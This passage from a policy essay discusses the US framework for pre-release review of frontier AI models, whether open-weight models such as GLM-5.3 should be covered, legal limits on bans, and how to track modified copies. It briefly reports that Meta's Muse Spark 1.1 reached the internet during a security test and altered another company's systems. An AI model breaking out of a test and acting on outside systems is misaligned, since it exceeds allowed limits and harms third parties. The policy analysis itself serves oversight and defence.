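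The framework that officials wrote to carry out the order excludes open-weight models, though the order itself does not. Officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and it contains a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Fortune (2026) reported much the same, citing people familiar with the process, one of whom said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

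The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the industry at the same meeting that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. The review still excluded open-weight models in August, and there has been no public sign of a change since. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so its current terms are hard for outsiders to check.

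Extending review to open models at "frontier level" might change little. If officials mean the level of the best model at the time, an open-weight model that stays several months behind will never qualify. Under that definition, GLM-5.3 would not have been reviewed, even though it was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A fixed threshold for hacking ability would work better, and officials could use the classified tests to set one.

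Officials have also asked companies to submit models that are nearly ready for launch, instead of early versions. This gives officials a more accurate picture of the final product, but they lose months of possible notice. If an early version already did well on the classified tests, they would know roughly what to expect by launch.

A policy process can use up much of the time before a model's weights are released. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The order came 56 days after that announcement, and the meeting with companies came on day 119. Z.AI was due to publish GLM-5.3's weights on about day 143. By then the United States had a voluntary review that did not cover the model and that Z.AI had little reason to join. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) says the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that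 China does not care about that.

Other parts of the order do not depend on any developer's cooperation. It gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates repairs. It also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. These steps make an attack harder whether the attacker uses a closed model or a downloaded one.

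### Whether to restrict open-weight models

In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) argues that the government should not try to ban open-weight models, because people can copy weights at almost no cost and people around the world already have them. Existing legal tools are also poorly suited to a ban. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exports to a named company but does not stop an American from downloading that company's free model. Export rules generally do not cover freely published software. A ban under emergency economic powers would run into an exemption for informational materials, which courts used in 2020 to block parts of the restrictions on TikTok.

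Stout wants the owners of AI services to do the policing, because they can see accounts, payments and patterns of use long before a regulator can. He also expects that a ban would mainly protect a few American firms from competition. His point about services is sound for closed models, but it applies to open ones only when people run them through a hosting company and that company monitors what they do. When Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, none of the hosts they tried blocked the work.

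NTIA had noted that the effectiveness of restrictions depends heavily on whether other countries adopt similar ones. That objection has become stronger since 2024, because the open-weight models that matched American models' hacking abilities in 2026 came from China. An American limit on publishing weights would not have prevented the release of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it might have kept American developers from publishing models that defenders could have used.

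MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, also opposes a general ban but wants the government to review open models and outlaw those that fail. He uses the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing version 1.1 rigorously but exempting version 1.2 because Meta chose to publish it. The exemption may also encourage developers to release weights to avoid review.

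MacCarthy answers the enforcement objection by noting that American law can reach the places where people get and run models, such as Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban would then push a dangerous model underground but not eliminate it. This argument is most plausible for the largest models, which need many expensive chips. It is weaker for small copies that run on a home computer, and attackers could still use ModelScope, Alibaba's platform in China. MacCarthy accepts that American law stops at the border and suggests cooperating with China on narrow, technical risks.

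Much of this dispute is about bans, but a government can test a model without being ready to ban it. Stout's legal objections are weak against a review that only informs defenders. Such a review would still need a copy of the model before release, which a foreign developer would have to agree to provide.

Congress has looked mostly at who uses the models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the growing use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their proposals to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives. The first proposal might protect federal systems from flaws in the models, but it would not slow an attacker or help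 officials learn sooner what a new model can do. The second could give officials earlier warning, because American developers are more likely than Chinese ones to let CAISI test a model before they publish it.

China's official advice focuses on disclosure. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, tell users about the risks and responsibilities of using a downloaded model, and specify prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues, who summarise the advice, describe no duty to show the government test results before release. Practice can differ from the advice. For example, Z.AI released GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which specifies no prohibited uses. The disclosure TC260 recommends helps careful users. It would also help defenders if developers included worst-case test results, but only from the day of release.

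### Keeping track of derivatives

Compute notices and pre-release tests cover the developer's original model. To find out what others have made from the weights, officials would need records from the platforms where people share modified copies. Tse and colleagues name Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope, and they expect customer checks and monitoring to shift to such platforms once the developer no longer controls access.

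For forecasting, a platform would have to record each derivative's parent model, upload date, training method and number of downloaders. It should also keep a copy of anything it takes down so that testers can still examine it. Officials would not need downloaders' names for this, and collecting them would probably drive away some legitimate researchers. Makers often omit or misstate a derivative's parent model, so the platform would also need software to infer it. Researchers have proposed a searchable atlas of public repositories that would help.

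Nobody could thoroughly test every modified version of a released model. Suppose people post 5,000 modified versions of a popular model in a year. Running a short automated test on all of them at $20 each would cost $100,000. Fully evaluating the 50 highest scorers at $10,000 each would bring the total to $600,000, compared with $50 million for fully evaluating all 5,000. The short test would have to measure knowledge and skill directly, because counting refusals would only show which versions had lost their safeguards.

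Platform records don't cover privately held copies, which may include the most dangerous ones. Incident reports can fill part of the gap. The EU requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents, but the developer of an open-weight model often won't hear of one. Victims, security firms and hosting companies are more likely to have the evidence. A useful report would name the model if investigators could identify it, and say whether someone had modified it and which part of the attack it had made easier. The clearinghouse in the June order could collect these reports in the United States, although the order does not give it that job. A report might be valuable even if nobody could identify the model, because it could show that criminals had an ability earlier than expected.

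Test results also go out of date. Tse and colleagues want developers to test again after any material change in a model's training data, post-training, architecture, tools or mode of release. Developers make most of these changes themselves, so they know about them. For released weights, testers also need to respond to outside events, such as a new training method, better software for running agents or a steep fall in the price of computing. An institute could keep the strongest open-weight models on its own machines and try each important new technique on one of them. If that model's score rose by more than a set amount, the institute would test the others as well.

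Testing on a fixed schedule would be too slow. Z.AI went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only 59 days, so even quarterly tests might not have caught the change until after the announcement.

The institute would also have to decide in advance who hears about an alarming result. Keeping the result secret would leave defenders unprepared and would not stop attackers who found the technique themselves. Publishing the technique could help other attackers. The institute could instead publish the score and the date immediately, and give the details only to the people who have to make the repairs.
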